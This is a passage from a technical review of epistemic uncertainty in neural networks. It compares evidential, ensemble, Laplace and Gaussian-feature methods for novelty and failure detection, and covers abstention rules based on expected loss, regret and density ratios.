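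One test suggests that disagreement between networks adds information beyond their averaged probabilities. In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), five networks trained on hospital records of intensive-care patients had to recognise newborns as novel. The highest averaged class probability gave an AUROC of 70.1%, while mutual information, which measures the networks' disagreement, gave 75.2%. The test used only one ensemble and one data set, with no repeated runs.

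A single network can't use a score that measures disagreement between networks, such as mutual information. In a table in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), an ordinary network scores exactly 50.0% by mutual information and a deep ensemble scores 65.8%. The 50.0% follows from the definition of mutual information, so it doesn't show how well the ordinary network could detect novel inputs with a score designed for one network.

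### Evidential networks

Evidential deep learning tries to measure ignorance with one pass through one network. The network outputs a non-negative amount of "evidence" for each class, which the method treats like a count of observed examples. The method converts these counts into probabilities by adding one to each and dividing by the new total. Its uncertainty score is the number of classes divided by that total.

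For our two penguin species, evidence of 8 for chinstrap and 0 for Adélie gives counts of 9 and 1. The probability of chinstrap is then 90%, and the uncertainty is 2/10, or 20%. Evidence of 89 and 9 also gives chinstrap 90%, but with an uncertainty of only 2%. With no evidence, each species gets 50% and the uncertainty is 100%. Novel inputs will hopefully produce little evidence.

In the probly benchmark, Bayesian networks often did no better than single networks. Evidential deep learning scored below the single network in all four columns. Posterior Network, which derives its counts from densities of learned features, was barely better than guessing on ImageNet. One of its successors had an AUROC of 25.6% on novel images similar to those in CIFAR-10, so when comparing a novel image with a familiar one, it usually ranked the novel image as more familiar.

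Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) defend the approach in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*. When Bayesian inference estimates class probabilities from counts, each observed label adds one to its class's count. A "tempered" version adds some other amount, which sets the weight of an observation relative to the prior. They interpret a network's evidence as this amount, learned separately for each input, and show that the usual training objectives then follow from a generalized form of Bayesian updating. On this view, many earlier variants are different choices of prior or of the weight given to the data.

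They also built a version that follows the theory more closely. It keeps the penalty that pulls predictions towards the prior for all training images, whereas the original method applies it only to misclassified ones. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the novel data, it scored 92.6%, against 79.1% for the original method and 85.0% for a strong earlier variant. On CIFAR-100 it scored 85.4%, below that variant's 87.7%. Its results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 6.0 and 5.1 points.

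These percentages are areas under a precision–recall curve, not AUROCs. On this measure, guessing scores the share of familiar images in the test rather than 50%. For the house numbers, that share would be 28% if the test used both full collections. The detection results include no deep ensemble, and many of the figures for rival methods come from earlier papers. The probly benchmark tested only the original method, so we can't tell from these two sources whether the new version would beat an ordinary network on ImageNet.

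In their defence of evidential learning, Liu, Gao and colleagues also concede that it uses a single estimate of the network's weights. They argue that it measures uncertainty about the class probabilities given those weights, and they accept the critics' finding that this uncertainty needn't vanish as the training data grow. An evidential network is therefore a plug-in model, Bayesian only in how it treats its outputs, so its poor results don't count against averaging over weights.

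### One network with a Gaussian on its features

Deep deterministic uncertainty, a method from Mukhoti and colleagues, is a stronger plug-in alternative to Bayesian networks. It trains one network with the spectral normalization described earlier, so that the features preserve distances between inputs, and then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. Inputs whose features have lower density under the resulting mixture get higher novelty scores. The entropy of the network's ordinary class probabilities separately measures uncertainty about the label.

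On CIFAR-10 it used one network instead of ten and roughly tied with the deep ensemble, scoring 89.9% against 90.1% on near novelty and 93.5% against 92.8% on far novelty. Only the credal scores, which need the ten networks, did clearly better. So on CIFAR-10, a better score on a single network achieves most of the gain that an ensemble makes over a single network's label uncertainty, much as it did on Raina and Schmah's digits.

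On ImageNet, by contrast, the method gained 1.9 points over the plain single network on far novelty, less than half the ensemble's gain. On near novelty it scored 68.1%, almost ten points below the plain network.

One likely reason is the number of features. A ResNet-50 feeds 2,048 features into its last layer, but ImageNet has only about 1,280 training images per class, so a class's own covariance matrix would have no inverse without some adjustment. An informative prior doesn't always solve the problem, since Linderman and colleagues' full-covariance model had one and still overfitted on ImageNet. The training method may also matter. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, cites earlier work by Postels and colleagues showing that single-pass methods of this type are sensitive to the choice of architecture and training.

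The benchmark's ImageNet results also omit the plug-in score best suited to near novelty, the relative Mahalanobis score. It needs only a pooled covariance matrix, which can easily be estimated from a million images. In Linderman and colleagues' tests, it detected near novelty about as well as the credal methods do in this benchmark, but they used a different network, so the two sets of results can't show which approach is better. A direct test would compute the relative score on the features of one of the ten ResNet-50s and compare it with the disagreement among all ten.

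## What limits the method in very large networks?

The exact average that works for a Gaussian class doesn't carry over to models with billions of parameters. Averaging over all of them takes too much computation, so designers treat a small part of the model as uncertain and plug in single values for the rest. With ample data, that small part is usually well determined, so averaging over it changes little. Averaging over it also can't flag an unfamiliar input if the plugged-in part makes that input look familiar.

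### Averaging over a small part of the model

A Gaussian approximation to the posterior over a network's weights needs a covariance for every pair of weights. For a billion weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁷ numbers, or a billion gigabytes at two bytes each. An ensemble doesn't need these covariances, but each member takes as much training as the original model.

*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) concludes that Bayesian inference, unlike maximum-likelihood training, does not scale well to big networks and data sets. It adds that nobody can interpret the effect of an individual weight, which rules out informative priors on the weights. Losing such priors matters because in the Gaussian tests with few examples, the prior often helped more than the averaging.

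One shortcut is to treat only the last layer as uncertain, which is enough to limit confidence far from the data in a two-class ReLU network. Another uses an adapter, a small set of extra weights for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller data set. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps a weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction:

W + A Bᵀ

A and B have only a few columns each. If W is 2,048 by 2,048, it has 4.2 million entries, while A and B with eight columns each have 32,768 together. The covariance matrix for those 32,768 entries has about 540 million distinct entries, which fits on one graphics card. Laplace-LoRA, a method by Yang and colleagues, applies the Laplace approximation to these adapter weights.

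Such shortcuts have some theoretical support. Earlier work cited in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network with only some random weights can, under fairly simple conditions, still represent any predictive distribution. But this requires the other weights to have suitable values, and in a large pretrained model, training has already fixed those values for another purpose.

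### What frozen features hide

Suppose the frozen layers reduce a penguin's bill to one feature, φ, which is its length. Take a gentoo and a chinstrap with bills 47.5 mm long, the first 15.0 mm deep and the second 18.4 mm:

φ(47.5, 15.0) = φ(47.5, 18.4) = 47.5

∫ P(y | 47.5, w) p(w | data) dw is the same for both birds

The second line holds for every posterior over the last layer's weights w, so approximating the posterior more accurately wouldn't help. A Gaussian process or a plug-in Mahalanobis distance has the same limitation if it uses only φ. Spectral normalization can reduce this kind of feature collapse, but adding it means retraining the layers the designer wanted to keep fixed.

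An adapter inside the network has an advantage because it can use a measurement that the original weights did not use, but only if the layers below it still pass that measurement on.

Averaging and compression can hide a difference from a novelty detector as effectively as the network's own layers can. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*. A vision–language–action policy is a network that receives camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own joint and position readings, and outputs movements. They added several novelty detectors to one frozen policy, then shifted the reported position of the robot's hand by 3 cm. A detector that used only the raw readings separated the shifted inputs perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%. One that used a summary of all the inputs scored 50%, the same as guessing.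 That summary combined the readings with almost 2,900 other numbers, and the detector compressed it to 512.

### When the training data are ample

A last layer that predicts a number by linear regression shows what happens to the remaining uncertainty. With a flat prior on its weights and a known noise variance σ², the predictive variance is

σ² · (1 + 1/N + D²/(N − 1))

Averaging over the weights raises the variance by a fraction of about D²/N, where N is the number of training examples and D is the Mahalanobis distance of the input's features from the mean of all the training features. With 2,048 features and 1.28 million examples, a typical D² is about 2,048, so the increase is 0.16%. For an input with ten times that D², the increase is 1.6%.

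As with the Student-t distribution, the widening fades as the data grow, and ranking inputs by Bayesian variance gives the same order as ranking them by D, which a plug-in detector can calculate directly. A classifier's last layer has no such exact formula, but Rosso and colleagues confirm that the variance under a linearized Laplace approximation also approaches a rate of decline of 1/N.

Epistemic uncertainty changes less regularly with the amount of data in whole networks. Rosso and colleagues trained image classifiers on growing subsets of their data, using dropout, ensembles and sampling methods. Epistemic uncertainty followed power laws whose exponents depended on the method and the training settings. When they combined dropout with an optimizer that seeks flat regions of the loss, uncertainty even rose with more data.

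Rosso and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to the adapter weights of a language model, Phi-2, and fine-tuned it on subsets of two data sets. The measured uncertainty was flat across subset sizes. They attribute this to the pretraining data, which vastly outnumber the fine-tuning data. Whatever the cause, uncertainty that doesn't change with the amount of fine-tuning data is probably a poor indicator of what fine-tuning didn't teach the model.

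More data may also fail to reduce epistemic uncertainty if it comes from the wrong inputs. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two regions of inputs. All the training inputs come from the first region, where the labels are coin flips. In the second region, a single hidden bit determines every label, so anyone predicting a label there starts with one bit of epistemic uncertainty. One labelled example from the second region removes that uncertainty, but no number of examples from the first reduces it.

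Networks can agree even when this uncertainty remains. Young considers predictors trained across many tasks to predict from the examples in their input, as language models can. With consistent training, all the members of an ensemble converge on the best available prediction, which in this case is 50%. The entropy of their average is still one bit, but their disagreement is zero, so the standard decomposition classifies the whole bit as aleatoric. In Young's experiments, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell by three orders of magnitude while the true value stayed flat.

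Young also analyses networks that fit one fixed data set exactly. The variance between members then comes from their random starting weights. Doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the variance even though the data are the same, so the size of the variance is an arbitrary measure of uncertainty. This matters less for detection, because the variance of every input is multiplied by the same factor.

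### Uncertain weights with certain predictions

One might expect a model with billions of weights to stay uncertain simply because no data set can determine them all. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, shows why this doesn't follow. Take a network with one input x and one hidden ReLU unit, whose input and output weights are both 1. It computes max(0, x). Now replace the unit with two, one with both weights equal to 0.6 and the other with both equal to 0.8:

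0.6 · max(0, 0.6x) + 0.8 · max(0, 0.8x) = 0.36 · max(0, x) + 0.64 · max(0, x) = max(0, x)

Both the function and the sum of the squared weights are unchanged. The sum is 2 in both cases, and a Gaussian prior depends only on that sum, so neither the data nor the prior favours one split over another. In this example, Rügamer's result implies that every split between 0 and 1 remains equally plausible even with unlimited data, while the variance of the predictions goes to zero.

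Part of the uncertainty about the weights exists even in a network of exactly the right size, because its hidden units can swap places. Rügamer generated data from a network with five hidden units and sampled from the posterior with training sets of 64 to 16,384 examples. With more data, the predictions converged on the true function, but the total variance of the weights stayed constant. In networks with up to 40 units, the sampled splits closely matched the theory.

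LoRA adapters have a similar redundancy, since reordering the columns of A and B together doesn't change their product. A wide posterior over adapter weights is therefore weak evidence that the predictions vary.

Rügamer's theorem assumes that the data eventually determine the function over the whole range of inputs considered, so it doesn't cover directions in which the training inputs never vary, such as the black corner pixels in Izmailov and colleagues' example. In those directions, uncertain weights do produce uncertain predictions.

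### Disagreement shrinks as networks grow

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, expected the predictions of larger networks to disagree more, because larger networks can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten small networks, and networks with dropout, varying the number of hidden units and the number of training images. On handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10 photographs, disagreement was low for the larger networks trained on few images, where the two had expected it to peak. Those networks disagreed less about unfamiliar house numbers than about familiar photographs, and the AUROC fell below 50%. Detection worked well when the larger networks had plenty of training images.

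Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, hypothesizes that a wide network resembles a group of networks whose probabilities are averaged, because it averages over many internal units. If the probabilities from single networks have variance v, averages over groups of 12 independent networks have variance v/12, so the groups disagree much less than their members do. To demonstrate this, Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups. As the groups grew, disagreement between them fell sharply, and their AUROC on house numbers slowly declined.

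To test this, Kirsch searched inside a single wide network for ten different sub-networks that still classified digits well. Their disagreement came close to that of a real ensemble, but they were worse at detecting pictures of clothing than the plain entropy of the original wide network. Kirsch says the results fit the hypothesis without proving it. They also show that restoring disagreement doesn't necessarily make a network good at detecting unfamiliar inputs again.

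Detection can improve even as disagreement shrinks. When Kirsch widened the digit networks, disagreement fell on both familiar and novel images, while the AUROC improved slightly. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, which used networks of 4 million to 41 million parameters and three held-out classes as novel inputs. In the largest networks, the epistemic part was only about 20% of the total uncertainty, yet detection had improved. The aleatoric part often detected the held-out classes better than the epistemic part did.

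Some of the shrinkage is an artefact of having few networks. Suppose ten networks give "chinstrap" an average probability of 99%. Christensen and colleagues prove that, with two classes and a given average, the epistemic part is largest when at most one network is less than certain. Here, nine networks would be at 100% and one at 90%, making the aleatoric part 0.047 bits and the epistemic part 0.034 bits, or 42% of the total. If the average rises to 99.9%, the epistemic share can be at most 29%. With 100 networks, an average of 99% could mean that 99 are certain of "chinstrap" and one is certain of "Adélie", which would make all the uncertainty epistemic. Larger networks are more confident, so the maximum epistemic share falls as networks grow if the number of networks in the ensemble stays fixed.

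This shrinkage needn't lower the AUROC, but a threshold chosen for a small network would flag fewer inputs in a large one.

Ensemble members can also keep making similar predictions when the inputs change and errors grow. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), the members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Under this kind of shift, the ensemble's log-likelihood was less than 3% better than a single network's. On a set of traffic data, a Gaussian process with much more epistemic uncertainty had a better likelihood than the ensemble.

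### Language models and their adapters

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, ask how much of a language model's ignorance disagreement can reveal. They start from the model's avoidable loss, which is its average logarithmic loss beyond that of a perfect predictor of the next piece of text. They split it into two parts:

avoidable loss of an average member = spread + avoidable loss of the ensemble

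The spread is the improvement from combining the members' predictions, and it is zero if they all agree. The other part includes the errors that all the members share, which no measure of disagreement can detect.

Across several families of models, disagreement fell as a power of model size, with exponents between 0.08 and 0.20, so a tenfold larger model has 17% to 37% less disagreement. The rest of the avoidable loss fell faster, by roughly 32% to 53% for the same increase in size. Disagreement therefore accounts for a growing share of the avoidable loss as models get larger. How fast that share grows depends on an estimate of the perfect predictor's loss, which nobody knows exactly.

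These results favor ensembles more than the image results alone do. In the larger models, spread was also better than entropy at identifying passages where a model's predictions differed most from those of a much larger reference model. Spread was higher on specialized material, such as chess games, chemical notation and computer-checked proofs, than on ordinary web text.

These results are for models trained separately or with substantial differences in training. Ensembles can save compute by sharing part of the training, but this removes much of the spread. When two models share the first half of their training, the spread between them is about 63% smaller than between fully independent models. If they share the first 90%, the fitted law predicts that it is 82% smaller.

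Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of adapters on models that were five-eighths of the way through training. The spread within these pairs was two to four times smaller than when they continued training all the weights from the same point. By their fitted law, the full continuations keep about 30% of the spread between independently trained models, so the adapter pairs keep roughly 8% to 15%. Even adapters with a rank of half the network's width kept less than half the spread of the full continuations.

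Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that Mühlematter and colleagues reported good diversity and calibration for LoRA ensembles in classification. The findings are compatible, because Mühlematter and colleagues compared LoRA ensembles with other models fine-tuned from a shared pretrained network. A LoRA ensemble can vary as much as other fine-tuned models and still miss most of the variation between separately pretrained ones. A Laplace approximation probably misses that variation too, because it stays near a single solution.

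### Robot policies

Keller and colleagues' detectors put a Gaussian process on top of a frozen policy and treat only that process as uncertain. It has a radial-basis kernel and uses the policy's internal features for observations from the training demonstrations. A new observation's score is the variance that remains after conditioning on those observations. The calculation doesn't require the correct actions, and it doesn't average over any of the policy's weights.

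The table compares two such detectors with the disagreement between two separately trained policies. One detector uses features that combine the images, instruction and robot readings, and the other uses features from the part of the network that produces actions. The AUROC measures how well each method tells altered starting observations from unaltered ones in simulated household tasks.

| Alteration | Combined features | Action features | Two policies |
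|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction translated into German | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| One typing error in the instruction | 86% | 97% | 82% |
| Light reduced to 40% | 80% | 84% | 77% |
| Target object moved by 10 cm | 76% | 82% | 69% |
| Reported hand position off by 3 cm | 50% | 62% | 62% |
| Average of 17 alterations | 81% | 86% | 80% |

A single policy with a Gaussian process therefore did at least as well as a small ensemble. The comparison doesn't show that the Gaussian process itself caused this result, because none of the seven other scores was a plain distance computed on the same features.

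Detecting an unfamiliar observation is also different from predicting failure. Mild image noise raised some detectors' scores with no observed drop in the policy's success rate. Across tasks, the average scores of Keller and colleagues' detectors correlated well with the policy's success rate, but the number of training demonstrations for each task correlated with it at least as well. Within a task, with ordinary starting positions, the best detector separated failures from successes with an AUROC of only 61%.

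Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, predict failure directly. They add random low-rank changes to some of a policy's weight matrices and measure how much the actions vary across five versions of the policy, the original and four altered ones. In simulated tasks with moved objects, changed scenery or altered object appearance, this measure separated failed from successful runs with an average AUROC of 86.6%, compared with 84.3% for the entropy of repeatedly sampled actions, 81.4% for their variance, and 73.6% and 62.5% for two detectors of unfamiliar features.

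The random changes aren't draws from a posterior, because the training data don't determine their size or direction. Lee and Har chose the size by testing how well different values separated failures from successes, whereas a posterior would set it without examples of failure. The best value was 0.6 for one simulated policy and 0.05 for another. On a real robot it was 0.1, with an AUROC of 75% on the tuning runs, and raising it to 0.3 lowered the AUROC to 40%.

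The real-robot test also reversed the ranking of the methods. The robot had learned to put a green cup in a box, and Lee and Har gave it a black one. A feature-novelty detector separated the failures with an AUROC of 94.8%, compared with 86.2% for the random changes. The detector, which also uses no posterior, trains a small network to imitate a fixed random network on familiar features and uses the imitation error as its score. With only 50 runs on one task, the result is weak evidence about which method is better in general.

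### Costs, and the case for paying them

Keller and colleagues timed their detectors in a test where the policy repeatedly received new demonstrations. The second column gives the extra computing time after each round of training, and the third gives the time needed to score 500 starting positions. The two-policy rows use different measures of disagreement.

| Score | Extra time per round | Time to score 500 positions |
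|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, combined features | 1.0 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Gaussian process, action features | 12.0 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Two policies, first measure | 44.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Two policies, second measure | 43.8 minutes | 38.8 minutes |

The second policy also needed about four hours of initial training. The detector that requires the least computation needs one pass through part of the policy and used 2.2 GiB of memory for scoring.

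The memory the method needs depends on the number of stored observations, not the size of the policy. With 10,000 observations, the kernel matrix has 100 million entries. With a million, it would have a trillion entries and take up four terabytes at four bytes per entry. A detector for a large language model would therefore have to summarize its training data first, which is the purpose of sparse approximations to Gaussian processes.

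Lee and Har's method needs no extra training, but it runs five versions of the policy for each prediction. A full ensemble of five would also need five passes, along with five training runs and five complete sets of weights. At the rank of 64 that Lee and Har used, each altered version of a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix stores a sixteenth as many numbers as a full copy. Using two versions instead of five lowered the average AUROC only from 86.6% to 85.2%.

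Some researchers think the method is worth using despite these limits. Papamarkou and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that Bayesian deep learning is needed in the age of large-scale AI. Rosso and colleagues argue that abundant data don't make it unnecessary, because even very large datasets are typically too small to make epistemic uncertainty negligible, and because decisions in areas such as medical diagnosis and driving need reliable uncertainty estimates. Their power laws support the first point, since measured uncertainty usually declined gradually with more data and did not vanish. But the remaining uncertainty isn't necessarily higher for unfamiliar inputs.

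Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call for larger ensembles of separately trained language models, partly because these might also predict better. Their scaling laws imply that, beyond some size, an ensemble will have a lower loss than one larger model with the same total training budget. In their tests, most ensembles still did worse than the larger model, but the gap generally narrowed as the models grew, and the ensembles already did better on some specialized material.

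## Which score should decide when a classifier abstains?

The tests so far have mostly measured how well a score separates novel inputs from familiar ones. Novelty is only one reason for a classifier to abstain, and the best score depends on the reason.

| Reason to abstain | Best score to threshold |
|---|---|
| To avoid errors | Expected loss of the prediction |
| To catch inputs from a new source | p_novel(x) / p_familiar(x) |
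| To avoid errors that a better-informed classifier would not make | Regret |

### Avoiding errors

Chow's 1970 rule for avoiding errors is to abstain whenever the expected loss from predicting, r(x), is greater than the loss from abstaining, ε. When every wrong label has a loss of 1, this is Hjort's "doubt" option, which abstains if no class probability exceeds 1 − ε. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) gives the version for a classifier that has only a finite training set. The rule has the same form, but the expected loss is calculated from the posterior predictive distribution, so it includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

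The abstention score should be based on the loss that matters when the classifier is used, as Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier show in theory and in experiments. If only wrong labels matter, the score is one minus the highest averaged class probability. If later decisions use the classifier's probabilities and logarithmic loss measures their quality, the score is entropy.

Chow's rule is only as good as the probabilities it uses. Our penguin classifier gives the average gentoo a 96% probability of being a chinstrap, so it calculates an expected loss of 4% when the actual loss is 100%.

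### Separating novel inputs from familiar ones

Suppose a detector may flag 5% of familiar inputs. It should flag the inputs where p_novel(x)/p_familiar(x) is highest, because that is where it catches the most novel inputs per false alarm. The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) shows that no other score catches more novel inputs at any given false-alarm rate.

A low density under the familiar classes is not enough to show that an input is novel. Li, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with familiar inputs that have a mean of 0 and novel inputs that have a mean of 2, both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of the novel density to the familiar density rises steadily with the input x, so ranking inputs by x gives the best possible AUROC, 92%. Ranking by the true density of the familiar inputs gives only 86%, because that density is the same at −2 and +2. A badly wrong model that centres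 the familiar inputs at −10 does better than the true one, because its density falls steadily as x rises over nearly all the data.

The ratio also doesn't depend on the classifier. Similarly, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that, under the standard definition of the task, the perfect detector is the same for every classifier. That detector would flag photographs from a new camera even if the classifier labelled all of them correctly.

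### Avoiding errors that knowledge would cure

Regret is the classifier's expected loss at an input minus the expected loss of the best prediction anyone could make knowing the true parameters. Predicting a fair coin flip has a high expected loss but no regret, since nobody could predict it better. Franc and Paplham prove that if the loss is the regret for predicting and δ for abstaining, the best rule is to abstain when the regret, averaged over the posterior, exceeds δ.

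Paplhám and colleagues give an example in which regret and expected loss lead to opposite choices. People are evenly split on whether one image shows a cat or a dog, and the classifier also gives each label 50%. Everyone agrees that a second image shows a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" only 55%. Under logarithmic loss, the first image has an expected loss of 1 bit and no regret. The second has an expected loss of 0.86 bits, all of it regret. A classifier that can abstain only once should therefore skip the first image to minimize expected loss, but the second to minimize regret. Under zero-one loss, the second image has no regret either, because the classifier's top label is correct.

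A classifier that can only answer "Adélie" or "chinstrap" has zero regret on a gentoo under zero-one loss. Both answers are wrong, so a classifier with perfect knowledge of those two species would do no better.

### What averaging over parameters estimates

For a Bayesian classifier whose model is correct, averaging over the posterior gives the expected regret directly. Under logarithmic loss, the expected regret is the mutual information defined earlier.

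The density ratio requires p_novel, which a posterior over the parameters of known classes doesn't provide. Disagreement can still help detect novel inputs, but only because both tend to occur where training examples are rare. Linderman and colleagues' mixture model approximates the ratio directly, using the prior predictive density in place of p_novel.

Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional problem in which every quantity is known. The true curve oscillates quickly in one region, the labels are noisy in another, and training examples are scarce in a third. They used each score to select the worst 20% of inputs. Selecting by expected loss gave the noisy region, selecting by regret gave places where the fitted curve was wrong, and selecting by the density ratio gave the region with few examples. The expected-loss and density-ratio selections hardly overlapped.

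### Fourteen methods ranked by each task

True regret usually can't be measured, because most data sets have only one label per input, which doesn't show how ambiguous the input is. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used data sets in which several people labelled each image. Their largest test used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They treated the share of people who chose each label as that label's true probability.

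The study compared fourteen methods and ranked each by its own epistemic score. The table gives the ranks of seven, with 1 as the best. For errors and regret, the ranking reflects how well the score orders the inputs, after adjusting for prediction quality.

| Method | Near novelty | Errors, log loss | Regret, log loss | Regret, zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
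| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 4 | 8 | 7 | 13 |
| Evidential deep learning | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Posterior Network | 6 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| SWAG | 11 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Distance-aware network (SNGP) | 12 | 6 | 3 | 11 |

Under logarithmic loss, the ranking by regret correlated at 0.18 with the ranking by near novelty and at 0.04 with the ranking by far novelty. These figures are imprecise because, with only fourteen methods, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.54 to be distinguishable from chance. Random variation between training runs doesn't explain the disagreement, though, since the regret rankings from different runs correlated at 0.93. Regret rankings were also stable between runs on five of eight smaller collections, and the median correlation between regret and novelty detection on those five was 0.21. The correlation was higher, at 0.64 for near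 novelty and 0.47 for far novelty, when the task was to estimate people's ages from photographs.

A classifier's rank can depend heavily on the choice of measure. Evidential deep learning ranked first at ordering the images by regret, but its probabilities were so poor that its total regret was the largest of the fourteen. Under Brier loss, it ranked thirteenth at ordering the images.

On CIFAR-10H, the rankings by errors and by regret had a correlation of 0.96, mostly because of the data. Regret made up about 69% of the expected loss there, and the two quantities put the images in almost the same order. On one collection of tree photographs, where Paplhám and colleagues trained the networks on the full distribution of human labels, regret made up only 23% of the loss and the correlation fell to 0.25.

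The epistemic score was rarely a method's best predictor of regret. Under logarithmic loss on CIFAR-10H, the aleatoric score ranked images by regret better than the epistemic score for thirteen of the fourteen methods, though sometimes only slightly. For the deep ensemble, the remaining error was 0.45 with the aleatoric score and 0.48 with mutual information, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is random. True ambiguity and true regret were strongly correlated on these images, so a good estimate of ambiguity could also rank them by regret. Mutual information is the right target in theory, but these approximations estimate it too poorly to benefit much.

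### One rule for errors and regret

A designer may care about both expected loss and regret. Paplhám and colleagues consider a classifier that must answer as often as possible while keeping the average loss and the average regret of its answers below set limits. Let A be the true aleatoric part of the loss at an input and E the regret, so that the expected loss is A + E. They prove that the best rule answers when

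(1 − λ)A + λE ≤ τ

for some threshold τ and some λ between ½ and 1.

This follows from giving each limit a weight. An accepted input uses up some of the loss limit, in proportion to A + E, and some of the regret limit, in proportion to E. It is worth accepting if the weighted sum of these two amounts is low enough. Regret counts towards both limits and ambiguity towards only one, so E never gets less weight than A in the sum. The result is Chow's rule when λ = ½ and the regret rule when λ = 1. In the cat and dog example, the rule switches from skipping the ambiguous image first to skipping the obvious cat first at λ = 0.54.

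Combining the two estimates has helped little. For the median method on CIFAR-10H, the best weighted sum came only 6% closer to the ideal trade-offs than the better single score. Even that figure is optimistic, because Paplhám and colleagues chose the weights on the test images.

The theorem covers familiar inputs only, so it doesn't tell a designer how much weight to give to novelty.

### Two objections to uncertainty as a novelty signal

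Li, Lu and colleagues first made their case in a 2025 ICML position paper, *Supervised classifiers answer the wrong questions for OOD detection*. They argue that epistemic uncertainty doesn't measure novelty. With unlimited familiar data, a model's parameters become certain and its epistemic uncertainty disappears, but novel inputs can still occur.

In one experiment, a last layer with a Laplace approximation over its weights was trained to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart. As the training set grew, the layer got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a plug-in layer. More examples of the familiar classes should make a detector better, so this is a serious defect.

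They also object to using distances between features. To estimate how well any detector could do with features from ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier on those features using both familiar and novel images. Even with the largest network they tried, the classifier's AUROC on the hardest novel images was more than five points below perfect. The Mahalanobis score improved by more than ten points on average when they used knowledge of the novel images to pick the most useful directions in the features. But the directions that helped with one collection of novel images made detection worse on others, so a designer can't pick them in advance.

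Training on examples of an "anything else" class has the same limitation. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

These results show that no score built from familiar data can be reliable for every kind of novelty. Such scores can still be useful, and many of the benchmark AUROCs above 90% come from them. The linear classifier's performance isn't a strict upper limit, since a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better.

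Some of the apparent failures also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), a response to the position paper, describes a benchmark whose novel set included a class the network had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The response presents this as complementing Li, Lu and colleagues' argument rather than rebutting it. It also reports a gap between ordinary detectors and ones that have seen the novel data.

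Young challenges the idea that epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would remove. In the earlier example, a hidden bit decides the labels in a region with no training examples. All the uncertainty there is epistemic when measured by mutual information, yet more data from the usual source never reduces it. Young proves that no division into aleatoric and epistemic parts can both agree with mutual information and define the epistemic part as whatever more training data removes. Young therefore proposes splitting epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

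The boundary between these parts is gradual. Suppose one training example in a thousand comes from the neglected region. A training set of 220 then has an 80% chance of containing no examples from that region, so on average 80% of the uncertainty remains. Adding familiar data can even increase the uncertainty. In one of Young's examples, the true epistemic uncertainty about a distant input rose by about a quarter as the training set grew from 2 to 32 examples.

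The two objections are compatible because they concern different models. Li, Lu and colleagues describe a last layer on fixed features, which has few parameters, and familiar examples can determine all of them. Epistemic uncertainty therefore disappears with more data. It persists in Young's model because one parameter affects only the neglected region, so familiar examples never determine it. A detector benefits from that parameter only if the designer thought to include it and the approximation keeps it uncertain. Young shows that ordinary ensembles can fail to keep it uncertain.

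The split also matters when deciding what to do after the classifier abstains. More measurements of Adélies and chinstraps would help with a bird near the boundary between those two species, but only measurements of gentoos would help with a gentoo.

### A thousand inputs

Suppose 50 of a classifier's 1,000 inputs are novel, and its detector catches 60% of novel inputs with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector flags 30 of the novel inputs, misses the other 20, and flags about 48 of the 950 familiar ones. Most of the flags are therefore false alarms, even though the detector is twelve times as likely to flag a novel input as a familiar one.

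In the next table, only the share of novel inputs changes. The last column gives the break-even cost of a missed novel input if someone checks every flagged input at a cost of 1 each. Above that break-even cost, using the detector is cheaper than having none.

| Novel share | Familiar inputs flagged | Novel inputs flagged | Novel inputs missed | Flags that are novel | Break-even cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
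| 0.1% | 50 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1% | 84 |
| 1% | 50 | 6 | 4 | 11% | 9.3 |
| 5% | 48 | 30 | 20 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 20% | 40 | 120 | 80 | 75% | 1.3 |

The AUROC is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on how common novel inputs are. Without the correction described earlier, a threshold set from a small class could produce several times as many false alarms.

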